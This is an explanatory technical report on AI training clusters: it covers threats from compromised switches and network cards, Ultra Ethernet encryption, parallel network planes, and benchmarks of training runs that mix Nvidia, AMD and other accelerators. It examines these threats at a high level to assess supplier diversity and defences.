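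Switches do even less than usual in OpenAI's clusters, which use Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a transport the company developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that the sending network card writes the whole route into each packet as a list of switches. Each switch checks that it is next on the list, removes its own entry, and looks up the following switch in a table that almost never changes after installation. This works on Nvidia's Spectrum chips and on Arista switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5. One cluster, which ran a production training job on 50,000 accelerators, has both Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips.

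Network cards are harder to mix than switches because the cards at both ends must use the same transport. Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026) note in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* that an MRC connection cannot work with an ordinary RoCE one, although MRC extends RoCE. Many MRC features are optional, so two conforming cards may handle failures differently. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all have cards that support MRC, but each of the four clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe uses cards from only one maker.

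### What a compromised switch can do

On an unencrypted network, a compromised switch can drop, delay, copy or alter packets. Dropped and delayed packets do more harm in training than in most other workloads, because every accelerator waits for the slowest transfer.

A thief who copies the traffic passing through a switch can collect a lot of data quickly. A current switch chip can forward 51.2 terabits per second, so it can carry two terabytes, the size of a large model, in about a third of a second. But the switch can send its copies only to other devices on the network, so the thief still needs a way to get them past the gateway.

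A trojan in a switch could corrupt training by altering data. For example, it could change a gradient from 0.5 to 5.0 on its way to the other chips, with the same effect as a faulty accelerator. Ethernet's checksums catch accidental damage, but their formula is public, so the trojan could calculate a new checksum to match. The trojan could also change where the data goes. Every MRC packet contains the memory address to write to and a number that authorizes the write, so a switch that reads both could forge packets that overwrite other data in the same memory region. MRC carries only writes, so the switch couldn't use it to request data from memory, but ordinary RoCE also allows reads.

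### What a compromised network card can do

A network card handles data before encryption and after decryption, and it has direct access to memory. A trojan in the card could read weights that no program had asked it to send, or overwrite them. The server can limit the card to certain regions of memory, but the training software has to give it access to those that hold the data being exchanged.

A single network card can access only a small part of a large model, but all the cards from one maker may together be able to access complete copies of it. In that case, adding a second maker only gives an attacker another company to target, as it does when accelerators from different makers share a training run by data parallelism.

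Cards also influence how traffic moves, because an MRC card can send a message that one of its ports is down so that other cards stop using that path. Sohan and colleagues' list of MRC features includes neither encryption nor authentication. Without protection from another layer, a compromised card might send false messages to push traffic away from working switches, and a compromised switch might forge a card's messages.

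A network card that stops working also cuts off its accelerator. In OpenAI's clusters, all of a card's ports share one optical module, and Araujo and colleagues report that training cannot continue through a failure of that module. If half the cards in a cluster stopped working, the operator would lose the use of half the accelerators, even if the accelerators themselves still worked.

### Encryption from card to card

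Ultra Ethernet has an optional security layer that treats switches as untrusted. According to Hoefler and colleagues, the sending card encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, under a 256-bit key and adds a 16-byte authentication tag. The tag depends on the key, the protected contents and the packet's network addresses. The receiving card recalculates the tag and rejects the packet if the result doesn't match.

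If a switch changes a gradient in an encrypted packet, it can't calculate a valid authentication tag without the key, so the receiver discards the packet and the sender transmits it again, probably along another path. Sequence numbers and counters let the receiver reject a valid packet that a switch has recorded and sent again later.

The encryption is secure only if the cards change keys often enough. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on what they assume about the attacker. A card at 800 gigabits per second sends roughly 25 million packets a second, so it would reach the lower limit in about five seconds and the upper one in about 16 minutes. To change keys this often, cards can derive new ones automatically from a shared key.

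| What the switch does | Without encryption | With Ultra Ethernet's security layer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies packets | Obtains readable data | Obtains encrypted data, plus addresses, sizes and timing |
| Alters or forges data | Can corrupt training | Receiver rejects the packets |
| Repeats old packets | May overwrite newer data | Receiver rejects the packets |
| Drops or delays packets | Slows or stops training | Slows or stops training |
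| Sends false congestion signals | Slows or diverts traffic | Slows or diverts traffic |
| Signals to an accomplice | Possible | Possible |

The congestion signals stay unprotected because honest switches have to mark packets or cut them down to their headers but don't have the key to calculate a new tag.

These signals can also carry hidden messages. A switch could send one bit with each packet by marking it or leaving it unmarked, so 64 packets would be enough to deliver a 64-bit trigger to a trojan in a network card. In the other direction, a card that chose freely among 256 paths could send up to 8 bits per packet, or 200 megabits per second at full speed. Both channels need a trojan at each end, so if the switches and cards came from independent suppliers, an attacker would have to compromise both.

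### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects the data from the switches but requires more trust in the network cards. All cards that exchange protected traffic belong to a secure domain and hold the same 256-bit domain key. If a compromised card leaks only that key, anyone with copies of the domain's traffic can read whatever was encrypted under it. Deriving a separate key for each sender doesn't prevent this, because the cards derive those keys from the domain key. An operator can give every training job its own domain, but all the cards on one job still need a common key.

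Using two makers' cards makes the key more likely to leak, since a trojan in either maker's cards would be enough. A compromise of the management system that distributes the keys could also leak them, whichever maker's cards are used.

The accelerator could instead encrypt data before passing it to the card. The operator would then have to trust the accelerator rather than the card, but the accelerator has to read the weights anyway. It would need circuits that can encrypt and decrypt 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, or encryption would take up its computing time. It would also have to block the card's access to the memory that holds the unencrypted weights.

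Ultra Ethernet's security layer doesn't cover the connection between a network card and memory. Hoefler and colleagues recommend combining it with TDISP, a protocol for verifying a device before a protected program gives it access. TDISP can detect an impostor or a wrongly configured card, but it probably wouldn't detect a trojan that the foundry had put in a genuine card.

Some current cards can encrypt at full speed. Broadcom says its 800-gigabit card, Thor Ultra, does this using PSP, an encryption protocol published by Google that influenced Ultra Ethernet's design. The card's other protections include authenticated firmware updates and the ability to prove its identity (ServeTheHome, 2026). These make it harder to install malicious firmware but don't protect against a circuit added during manufacturing.

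Rambus sells network card designers a ready-made circuit for Ultra Ethernet's own encryption and rates the circuit at up to 1.6 terabits per second. But if several card makers license it, their cards will share a supplier for the part that uses the encryption keys.

Buyers should also check which kind of encryption a product offers. Broadcom engineer Vaidya (2026) lists MACsec alongside PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer in *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*. MACsec normally encrypts traffic one cable at a time, with every switch decrypting it and encrypting it again for the next cable. This protects against someone tapping a cable but not against a compromised switch.

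### Networks built in parallel planes

If a maker's switches stop, encryption can't keep traffic moving, so the operator needs a second route that doesn't depend on them. Many new clusters have several such routes because their networks consist of parallel planes, each a separate network that reaches every card.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes splitting a network card's 800 gigabits per second of capacity into eight ports of 100 gigabits, each connected to a different plane. A switch chip that offers 64 ports at 800 gigabits can likewise offer 512 at 100. With more ports per switch, two tiers of switches can connect about 131,000 accelerators, where a single-plane network would need three or four tiers. Araujo and colleagues calculate that the two-tier design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches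 as a three-tier network. Operators therefore have a reason to build planes even if they don't care about supplier diversity.

The planes meet only at the network cards, so each plane can use a different maker's switches. For example, each card might connect to four planes at 200 gigabits per second each, with maker A's switches in two planes and maker B's in the other two. If all of B's switches stop working, every card still has 400 of its 800 gigabits per second.

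How much a loss of network capacity slows training depends on how much of the communication takes place while the accelerators are computing. Suppose each step needs 10 seconds of computing, and the accelerators can exchange data throughout. If the exchange takes 4 seconds on the full network, it takes 8 seconds with half the capacity, and the step still lasts 10 seconds. An exchange that normally takes 7 seconds would take 14, making each step 40 percent longer.

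Dividing the makers by tier would have the opposite effect. If A supplied the first tier of every plane and B the second, all traffic between distant machines would need both makers' switches, so either maker could stop the run.

### Moving traffic off the failed planes

The training run continues only if its connections can use the remaining planes. Older transports assign each connection to one path, so any connection on a failed plane stalls, and the accelerators wait for it. If 20 connections choose among the four planes at random, the chance that none uses B's two planes is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. OpenAI notes that before MRC, losing a single link between a card and its first switch would make the training job fail.

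MRC spreads the packets of every connection across all planes. When a link to a first-tier switch goes down, the card stops using that plane and signals the other cards to do the same, which typically takes a few seconds. Araujo and colleagues tested this by disabling four of a card's eight links. The card's speed settled at about half and recovered when the links came back. They don't report a test in which half the planes in a whole cluster failed at once.

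In a training job with 75,000 accelerators, a single second-tier switch stopped forwarding packets but still appeared to be running. About a quarter of the connections lost packets. Training slowed briefly, then recovered as the network cards routed traffic around the switch. Rebooting the switch later had no effect on the job.

A trojan could do more damage by leaving its switches partly working. MRC normally replaces a bad path with another in the same plane, to keep the planes equally loaded, so if a large part of one plane fails while the cards' own links stay up, that plane can slow the others. In a test with 64 accelerators, randomly losing 0.1 percent of packets had little effect on large transfers, but losing 1 percent cut their speed to about a third of what it should have been. The test dropped packets in every plane, so a trojan in only some of them should do less harm.

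OpenAI's clusters have separate monitoring software that sends test packets over every link each millisecond, and the operator can set the network cards to avoid a bad plane. Since healthy planes carry almost identical traffic, an odd pattern in all of one maker's planes and none of the other's would also suggest which maker to investigate.

Araujo and colleagues don't say how the cluster with both Nvidia and Broadcom chips divides them among its four planes. Even if each plane used only one company's chips, this would protect mainly against a compromised chip designer. TSMC reportedly makes both companies' switch chips, so an attacker who controlled TSMC might be able to stop all four planes.

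### One operating system or several

Large operators have run switches with different makers' chips for years. Meta's published switch designs include two closely related models, the Wedge 400 with a Broadcom chip and the Wedge 400C with a Cisco chip. Both run FBOSS, Meta's switch software. SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft started, also supports chips from several companies. It uses the same standard commands for every chip, and each maker's driver translates them.

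A common operating system saves staff from learning a new set of tools for every brand, but one malicious or faulty update could stop both makers' switches. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 data center switches in which software bugs caused 17 percent of failures. An operator could run different software on different planes, or at least update one maker's planes first and wait before updating the rest.

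### What a mixed network costs to run

Different switch chips have different buffers and may start marking packets to signal congestion at different queue lengths. If supplier A's switches mark packets earlier than supplier B's, senders will slow down sooner in A's planes, even when both suppliers' planes are equally busy. Staff have to adjust the settings until the planes behave alike.

Mixing switch suppliers was harder when switches did most of the load balancing. Broadcom and Cisco sell switches that spread traffic well by themselves, but Araujo and colleagues point out that these systems are proprietary and need the same kind of switch throughout the network. MRC and Ultra Ethernet let the network cards choose the paths, which makes the switches easier to replace but the network more dependent on the cards.

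*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, shows how much work a fair comparison takes. Testers should record the switch chip and its revision, the buffer design, the operating system, the cables, and the network card's model and firmware. One test sends bursts from up to 32 machines to a single receiver, and testers repeat it at least 50 times for every burst length. Two switch makers and two card makers give four combinations to test, or 16 if each product has both an old and a new firmware version in service during an upgrade.

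Finding faults can also take longer, since each supplier may blame the other's equipment. OpenAI's monitoring software helps by letting a machine send a test packet to a chosen switch and back to itself. If packets return from the first-tier switch but not from the second-tier switch, the fault lies beyond the first. These tests rely on the cards that send the packets, so an operator worried about the cards would want some independent measurements.

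### Switches that add up the gradients

As with UALink 2.0's in-network computing, a switch that adds up gradients has to read them, so encryption between network cards no longer prevents the switch from copying or altering them.

Operators have a strong reason to accept the risk. *From Transport to Collectives* (Jose, 2026) reports that Microsoft sped up some collective operations by more than 2.2 times by using NVLink SHARP, Nvidia's version of this feature. A whole training step would gain much less, because communication is only part of it. Microsoft's software can also run collective operations without the feature, so an operator who doesn't trust the switches can turn it off and accept slower communication.

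In principle, the accelerators could hide their gradients from the switch by adding masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two chips hold the values 20 and 50, share a secret random number, 37, and use arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The first chip adds 37 and sends 57, and the second subtracts 37 and sends 13. The switch adds these and returns the correct total, 70. This hides the individual values from the switch, but not the total, unless the chips mask that too. The method needs whole-number arithmetic that wraps around exactly, whereas training normally uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so the chips would have to convert their gradients first.

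Masks don't stop the switch from returning a false total, but the chips can detect one with a second calculation. Suppose two chips have gradients of (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) for the same two weights. They share two secret multipliers, 3 and 7. The first chip's check value is 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.3, and the second's is 3.3. The chips exchange these values over an encrypted connection, without having the switch add them. The correct totals, 0.6 and 0.4, give 3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4 = 4.6, which matches 1.3 + 3.3. If the switch returned 0.6 and 0.9, the result would be 8.1, and the chips would reject the totals. One check value can cover millions of gradients, so the check adds little traffic. But rounding normally causes small mismatches, and a trojan could hide small changes among them.

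## Dividing one training run among different accelerators

Accelerators that share a training run exchange numbers and add them up, and each maker supplies its own software for this. An operator who combines two makers' accelerators in one run has to get them to exchange data, then divide the work so that the faster ones don't spend much time waiting.

### Why NCCL and RCCL can't join one operation

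Nvidia's library for collective operations is NCCL, and AMD's is RCCL. AMD based its library on Nvidia's code, and training programs call the two in almost the same way. But an all-reduce that NCCL runs can't include an AMD accelerator.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HetCCL*, trace this to how engineers build the libraries. Each library contains kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator and move and add the data. Nvidia's compiler produces instructions that only Nvidia chips can execute, and AMD's produces instructions for AMD chips. The rest of the library runs on the server's main processor and controls the accelerator through the maker's own commands, CUDA for Nvidia and HIP for AMD. Microsoft and Meta have written libraries that support both makers, but an engineer has to choose one maker when compiling the program. The finished program works on a cluster with only Nvidia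 accelerators or only AMD accelerators, but not on a mixture.

### Two routes between unlike accelerators

The simplest way around this is to send data through host memory, the main memory of each server. The sending accelerator copies the data into its server's memory, the server sends it over the network to the other server's memory, and the receiving accelerator copies it from there. Gloo, an open-source library, works this way. It suits almost any accelerator because the accelerator only needs to be able to copy data to and from host memory.

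The extra copies are slow. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *HetCCL*, timed them during two-gigabyte transfers. Copying data into host memory and out again took more than 3.8 times as long as making two copies within the accelerators' own memory.

The faster route uses RDMA. Each accelerator reserves a buffer in its own memory, using its maker's commands, and the server registers that buffer with the network card. The sending card then reads directly from one accelerator's buffer, and the receiving card writes directly into the other's. Both cards work the same way regardless of who made the accelerators. Kim and colleagues found that this doesn't require modified drivers, though many engineers assume it does. The data doesn't need translating either, because Nvidia and AMD accelerators store numbers in the same byte order.

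Wang and colleagues measured more than six times Gloo's bandwidth between an Nvidia accelerator and another maker's, even though Gloo also used RDMA between servers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that direct transfers cut delays almost tenfold on average in *H2*, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The host route in their comparison used ordinary internet protocols, so some of that gain comes from RDMA rather than from skipping host memory.

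The slower route has an advantage for an operator who worries about trojans, because software on the main processor could encrypt or check the data as it passes between two suppliers' accelerators. But this would also expose the data to whoever made the processor.

### Adding up numbers from two makers' chips

An all-reduce needs some chip to add the data as well as move it. Suppose two Nvidia accelerators hold gradients of 0.2 and 0.1 for the same weight, and two AMD accelerators hold 0.4 and 0.5. NCCL can add the first pair to get 0.3, and RCCL can add the second to get 0.9. The two groups then exchange these subtotals, add them to get 1.2, and pass the total to all their members.

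Neither library covers the last addition. An engineer could write a kernel for each type of chip, but some smaller makers give outsiders no practical way to do that. Wang and colleagues instead send the AMD subtotal to an Nvidia accelerator that has nothing stored in that position. NCCL then adds 0.3 and 0.9 as if both numbers had come from Nvidia chips.

The method reduces bandwidth because it needs more traffic within each group. In tests with Nvidia A800s and three unnamed makers' accelerators, the mixed all-reduce reached at most 70.8 percent of the bandwidth that the slower maker's own library achieved. An operation that collects data without adding it reached 85.7 to 97.8 percent. Wang and colleagues also divided 32 identical Nvidia accelerators into two groups and made the groups communicate as if they came from different makers. The all-reduce then ran at 59.1 percent of NCCL's bandwidth,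 so the method causes much of the loss even when the chips are the same.

### HetCCL on 16 accelerators

Kim and colleagues' HetCCL packages each maker's kernels separately and loads the right ones on each server. A thin layer of software translates general commands, such as one to reserve memory, into CUDA or HIP. HetCCL replaces NCCL and RCCL when the training program starts, so developers don't have to change their code. However, both makers' accelerators then depend on HetCCL, and a malicious version could interfere with both.

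The test cluster had two servers with four Nvidia V100s each and two with four AMD Radeon Pro W7800s each. The V100 dates from 2017, and the W7800 is a workstation card. The models had 125 million to 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The researchers divided the work by data parallelism, so both makers' chips ran the whole model on different examples. The V100s trained about twice as fast as the W7800s, so they received about twice as many examples. In a batch of 12, for instance, a V100 would process 8 examples and a W7800 4, and both would finish at about the same time.

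All 16 accelerators together trained up to 1.48 times as fast as the eight Nvidia accelerators alone and up to 2.97 times as fast as the eight AMD accelerators alone. Because the Nvidia half was twice as fast as the AMD half, a perfect combination would have reached 1.5 and 3 times. Averaged over the models, the mixed cluster delivered about 90 percent of the combined throughput of the two halves running separately.

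Giving the faster chips more examples sped up training by 22 percent for the smallest model but only 8 percent for the largest, where communication took up more of each step. Kim and colleagues had no mixed cluster of newer accelerators. They ran HetCCL separately on a server of Nvidia H100s and a server of AMD MI300Xs and found no loss of speed.

### H200s and MI325Xs in one run

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected two servers with recent data center accelerators, one with eight Nvidia H200s and the other with eight AMD MI325Xs. They trained two language models, Llama 8B and Qwen2 7B, for 500 steps each. They divided each model by layers, with 15 of Llama's 32 layers and 12 of Qwen2's 28 on the AMD accelerators and the rest on the Nvidia ones.

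With direct transfers, the mixed runs reached 98.2 percent of the Nvidia-only throughput for Llama and 94.4 percent for Qwen. These percentages must compare throughput per accelerator, because the mixed runs used 16 accelerators and the Nvidia-only runs used 8.

The mixed runs were only 0.9 percent (Llama) and 2.3 percent (Qwen) faster than runs on the AMD accelerators alone, which puts the AMD server at about 97 and 92 percent of the Nvidia server's speed. The experiment is good evidence that connecting the two makers' chips slows training only slightly, at least with two servers. It is weaker evidence that software can balance chips of very different speeds, because these chips were almost equally fast.

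Despite the similar interfaces, Hu and colleagues report that training frequently hung during development and took extensive debugging to stabilize. They also warn that dividing the layers poorly can make a mixed run slower than a run on the slower maker's chips alone.

The two experiments that combined AMD and Nvidia accelerators both used Nvidia network cards, which limits the security benefit of mixing suppliers. Every network card in Hu and colleagues' servers was a BlueField-3, and Kim and colleagues used ConnectX-6 cards from Nvidia's Mellanox, so a trojan in the cards could have reached both makers' accelerators. TSMC also manufactures both companies' data center accelerators.

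### Why different chips usually get different layers

Most mixed systems use pipeline parallelism between different makers' accelerators and keep data and tensor parallelism within each maker's group. A pipeline stage only has to send its results to the next stage and later receive gradients back. These are simple chip-to-chip transfers, and the accelerators can keep computing during them. Data and tensor parallelism need all-reduces and similar operations, which the makers' own libraries handle much better than any mixed library.

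Assigning each pipeline stage to one type of accelerator also suits the hardware, since tensor parallelism usually stays inside a server and a server normally contains only one type. Tang and colleagues add that a common library for collective operations gets harder to write with each new type of chip, whereas a simple transfer has to work only between neighboring stages.

Engineers chose this arrangement for speed, but it also limits which layers each supplier's chips expose. But in practice, memory may determine which supplier gets which layers. The early stages of a pipeline start on new examples before the gradients for the first ones come back, so they must store intermediate results for many examples at once. H2 therefore assigns the early layers to the chips with the most memory. An operator who wanted a particular supplier to have only the late layers might have to give up some speed.

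### How long a step takes

To keep all the stages busy, the operator divides each batch into microbatches. While the second stage works on the first microbatch, the first stage can start on the second. H2 estimates the time for one complete training step as

T = maxᵢ ( b · Cᵢ + Uᵢ + α · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cⱼ )

where

- *T* is the time for the step
- *i* is a pipeline stage, and maxᵢ means that the slowest one sets the time
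- *b* is the number of microbatches
- *Cᵢ* is the time stage *i* needs to process one microbatch, forwards and backwards
- *Uᵢ* is the time stage *i* needs to update its weights, including any wait for gradients
- Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Cⱼ* is the time all the other stages need for one microbatch
- *α* is the bubble coefficient, which sets how much of that time a stage spends idle while the pipeline fills and empties

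With the ordinary schedule that H2 uses, *α* is 1. Some newer schedules bring it close to 0.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the pipeline has two stages, and each batch has 8 microbatches. A fast chip takes 1 millisecond per layer for each microbatch, and a slow chip takes 2. If each gets 16 layers, the fast chip needs 16 ms per microbatch and the slow chip needs 32. Ignoring the update time, the slow chip determines the length of the step:

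T = 8 × 32 + 16 = 272 ms

The fast chip is idle for about half of that time. If it runs 21 layers and the slow chip runs 11, they need 21 and 22 ms per microbatch, and the step takes 8 × 22 + 21 = 197 ms. Moving one more layer to the fast chip saves only another millisecond.

| Chips | Layers on each | Time per microbatch | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fast | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 ms | 144 ms |
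| Fast and slow, even split | 16 and 16 | 16 and 32 ms | 272 ms |
| Fast and slow, split by speed | 21 and 11 | 21 and 22 ms | 197 ms |
| Two slow | 16 and 16 | 32 and 32 ms | 288 ms |

With an even split, replacing one of two slow chips with a fast one saves only 16 ms. With the 21/11 split, two mixed pairs would process about 10.2 batches per second, only slightly fewer than the 10.4 that the same four chips would process if sorted into a fast pair and a slow pair.

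Using more microbatches reduces the share of each step that the slow chip spends idle. In the 197 ms step, it is idle for 21 ms, or 11 percent of the time. With 32 microbatches, the step would take 725 ms and the idle time would still be 21 ms, or 3 percent.

Answering users' requests is harder to divide in this way, because the model produces each answer one piece at a time, which leaves the accelerators little other work to do while they wait. *PrismServe* (2025) reports that pipelines across two makers' accelerators reached only 41 to 43 percent of the throughput of the fastest single server when handling eight requests at once. Pipelines across two servers from the same maker also lost between 24 and 56 percent, so much of the loss comes from splitting the work between servers. A developer that mixes makers for training may still prefer to serve the finished model on one maker's chips.

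### When the layers don't fit

The 21/11 split is possible only if the fast chip has enough memory for 21 layers. If it has room for only 12, the slow chip has to take 20, and a step takes 8 × 40 + 12 = 332 ms, which is longer than with two slow chips.

*MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) reports this problem on real hardware. One maker's accelerator had 32 gigabytes of memory and the other's had 64. The paper doesn't name the makers in this test, but the specifications match those it lists for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Dividing a 32-layer Llama 2 model according to the chips' measured speeds would have put 21 layers on the accelerator with less memory, but it couldn't hold that many. An 8/24 split fit but ran at 55 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), whereas the two makers' chips reached 70 and 86 without mixing. The chip with 8 layers was idle for about 59 percent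 of each cycle.

One remedy is recomputation, in which the chip throws away most of its intermediate results and calculates them again when it works backwards through the layers. This saves memory but takes more time. In the example, suppose recomputation lets the fast chip hold 19 layers and makes each layer take a third longer. The fast chip then needs 25.3 ms per microbatch, the slow chip needs 26 ms for the other 13 layers, and a step takes about 233 ms, which is well below 332 ms but still above 197 ms.

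Older systems usually apply the same recomputation setting to every chip. MemX can use recomputation heavily on chips with little memory and sparingly on the rest. It predicts the speed and memory use of each arrangement from a few measurements, and can search 31,240 arrangements in 26.5 seconds. Meng and colleagues estimate that measuring them all would take about 17 days. The predictions were off by 12 percent on average, but MemX still picked the arrangement that turned out best, while the four systems it was compared with did not. The measurements covered at most 20 accelerators, and the results for 40 and 60 come from simulation.

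### H2 and its "superlinear" speedup

Tang and colleagues tested H2 on a much larger scale, with a model of 100 billion weights and four types of accelerator from different makers. They don't name the chips, so a reader can't tell which foundries made them. They first trained the model separately on 256 chips of each type.

| Chip type | Peak speed compared with an Nvidia A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
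|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | Less than 0.5 times | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Type D has by far the highest peak speed but came third because the model didn't fit comfortably in its memory. Some data had to go into the servers' main memory, and each layer had to be split across eight chips, which meant more communication.

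The researchers then combined 256 chips of each type into a cluster of 1,024. To prepare, they had put a common interface with more than 300 standard operations over the four makers' software, and checked that each type's training loss stayed close to an A100's. H2's search program chose how many layers each type received, how to divide each stage among its chips, and which types used recomputation. The search took about five seconds for this cluster.

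H2 calls its speedup superlinear, meaning that the whole cluster does more than the sum of its parts. The sum here is the throughput of the four separate groups, or

256 × (136.9 + 143.7 + 46.2 + 99.5) ≈ 109,000 tokens per second

The mixed cluster reached 104.29 percent of this sum, or about 114,000. A 768-chip cluster without type D reached 109.03 percent of its own sum. The paper's best result, 16.37 percent above the separate groups, must therefore come from one of its larger runs, which combined only types A and B.

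A mixture of chips can train faster than the combined speed of its chips running separately, because their memory differs. Type B is fast but short of memory, so on its own it has to use recomputation or split its layers more finely, and both slow it down. In the mixture, type A, which has more memory, takes the early layers, and type B takes the later ones, where it needs less memory and can run at full speed. Mixing thus removed a slowdown that was present in type B's baseline. Chips that already had plenty of memory would gain much less.

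The comparison also favors the mixture more than the word "superlinear" suggests. A uniform cluster of 1,024 type B chips would process about 147,000 tokens per second if each chip kept the speed it had in the group of 256. The four-type mixture reached about 77 percent of that speed, mainly because a quarter of its chips were the slow type C. A developer who can buy enough of the best chip would still train faster by using only that chip.

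The result also depended on batch size. The mixed cluster reached 104.29 percent with a batch of 8 million tokens, equal to the four groups' batches combined, but only 77.45 percent with a batch of 2 million, the size each group of 256 had used alone. A uniform cluster of the same size would also have lost efficiency with the smaller batch, so the shortfall overstates the loss caused by mixing. The paper has no run on such a cluster, which would have been the most useful comparison.

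Tang and colleagues also turned off parts of the system one at a time, in a cluster of 1,408 chips of types A and B. Giving every stage the same share of the work made each training step 26.4 percent longer, while sending data through host memory instead of using direct RDMA made it only 10.1 percent longer. An operator who wanted server software to check or encrypt all data passing between two suppliers' chips might therefore accept the slowdown from using host memory, although the checking or encryption would add more time.

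### What mixing one maker's generations proves

Much of the research on mixed training combines older and newer accelerators from the same maker. Many organizations own such a mix because they buy new chips every year or two and keep the old ones. *HexiScale*, a paper by Yan, Jiang and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, describes training models of 7 to 30 billion weights on mixed GPUs. It reports performance similar to that of uniform clusters with the same theoretical computing power, and 1.5 to 2.4 times the throughput of earlier systems for mixed clusters.

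*Zorse*, by Guo, Anand and colleagues, presented at the same conference, covers models with up to 65 billion weights and clusters of up to 128 GPUs. One cluster combined four Nvidia H100s with sixteen A100s. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 but has only slightly more memory, so the H100s ran short of memory before they had work in proportion to their speed. Zorse keeps in a GPU's memory only the layers it needs now or very soon, and moves the others to the server's main memory. With the largest model, this made Zorse about 2.6 times as fast as HexiScale on the same cluster. With a smaller model, the H100s and A100s together came within five percentage points of the efficiency they reached separately.

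These systems are good evidence that software can divide work among chips with different speeds, memory and network links without wasting most of their capacity. The memory problem in MemX also occurs among chips from a single maker, such as Nvidia's H100 and A100.

But all the GPUs in Zorse's clusters were Nvidia's. They ran the same kernels and used NCCL within each group. For some transfers between groups, Guo and colleagues switched to Gloo, because NCCL could have left GPUs waiting for each other forever. Gloo also works between accelerators from different makers, so the overall design might carry over to clusters that mix them. The kernels, the collective operations and the matching of numerical results would still need the kind of work that Tang and colleagues did for H2.

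Newer systems have the same limitation. *ETH* (2026) tests a scheduler on three versions of Huawei's Ascend accelerator and, separately, on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, but never on both makers' chips together. In *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the Nvidia A100 and the wafer-sized Cerebras WSE-3 separately and used a simulator to estimate how a combined training run would perform. They conclude that the benefit of combining such different designs depends on whether the operator can divide the work flexibly enough to suit both.

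*Hetu v2* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) could help an operator recover from a payload that stops one supplier's chips. The software is designed to divide a run unequally among devices and to change the division during training, without a restart. Li, Fu and colleagues designed it for ordinary breakdowns, and note that Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 148 of them from faulty GPUs. Losing half a cluster at once is a far bigger disturbance, and the operator would still need a checkpoint if the lost chips held the only current copy of some layers.

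### How far published runs are from the frontier

| Study | Largest mixed cluster | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 16 accelerators | Nvidia and AMD |
| Hu and colleagues | 16 accelerators | Nvidia and AMD |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 servers | Nvidia and one unnamed |
| *HETHUB* | 768 accelerators | AMD and one unnamed |
| Tang and colleagues | 2,432 accelerators | Two unnamed |

*HETHUB* (2024) was an early attempt to use a large mix of accelerators. Its biggest cluster had one AMD accelerator for every five from an unnamed maker and connected the two groups by Ethernet at only 25 gigabits per second. The largest published training run to mix makers is the H2 run from a year later, which used 2,432 chips (384 of type A and 2,048 of type B).

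Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025). OpenAI's 75,000-accelerator job used about 31 times as many accelerators as the largest H2 run. If OpenAI's accelerators were H100s or better, its job had roughly a hundred times the computing power or more, because an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, and types A and B are both slower than an A100.

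The published tests were also short. Kim and colleagues compared the training loss of mixed and uniform clusters over 1,000 steps, and Hu and colleagues did so over 500. A frontier run lasts weeks or months, so rare software faults have much more time to appear. Hu and colleagues had to debug hangs on two servers, and in a synchronous run one such hang would stop every accelerator in the cluster.

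None of this suggests a physical limit on the size of a mixed cluster. A pipeline stage exchanges data only with its neighbors, so adding more copies of the same pipeline doesn't create new kinds of connection between makers. The larger obstacle may be that the companies with the biggest clusters have had little reason to try. Researchers who mix makers mostly do so because they can't get enough of one maker's chips or want to keep using old ones. A frontier developer that can fill a cluster with one accelerator would have to write a second set of kernels, do a second round of tuning and accept some lost speed, mainly as insurance. Loosely coupled training, in which separate clusters exchange results only occasionally, would avoid some of these problems.

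## Why different chips give different numbers

Accelerators from two makers usually compute slightly different gradients from the same weights and training examples, even when neither has a fault. Most of the differences are tiny and come from rounding, but each training step builds on the results of the one before, so an operator who mixes suppliers has to find out whether the differences stay harmless.

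### Rounding and the order of addition

Accelerators store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight binary digits. When a result falls between two numbers the format can represent, the chip rounds it to one of them.

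This makes a sum depend on the order of addition. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a short example:

(0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 1 + 2 = 3

0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 0.5 + 2 = 2

In the second line, the exact sum of 0.5 + 2 is 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. The standard rule for ties rounds it to 2, and the same happens when the chip adds the other 0.5.

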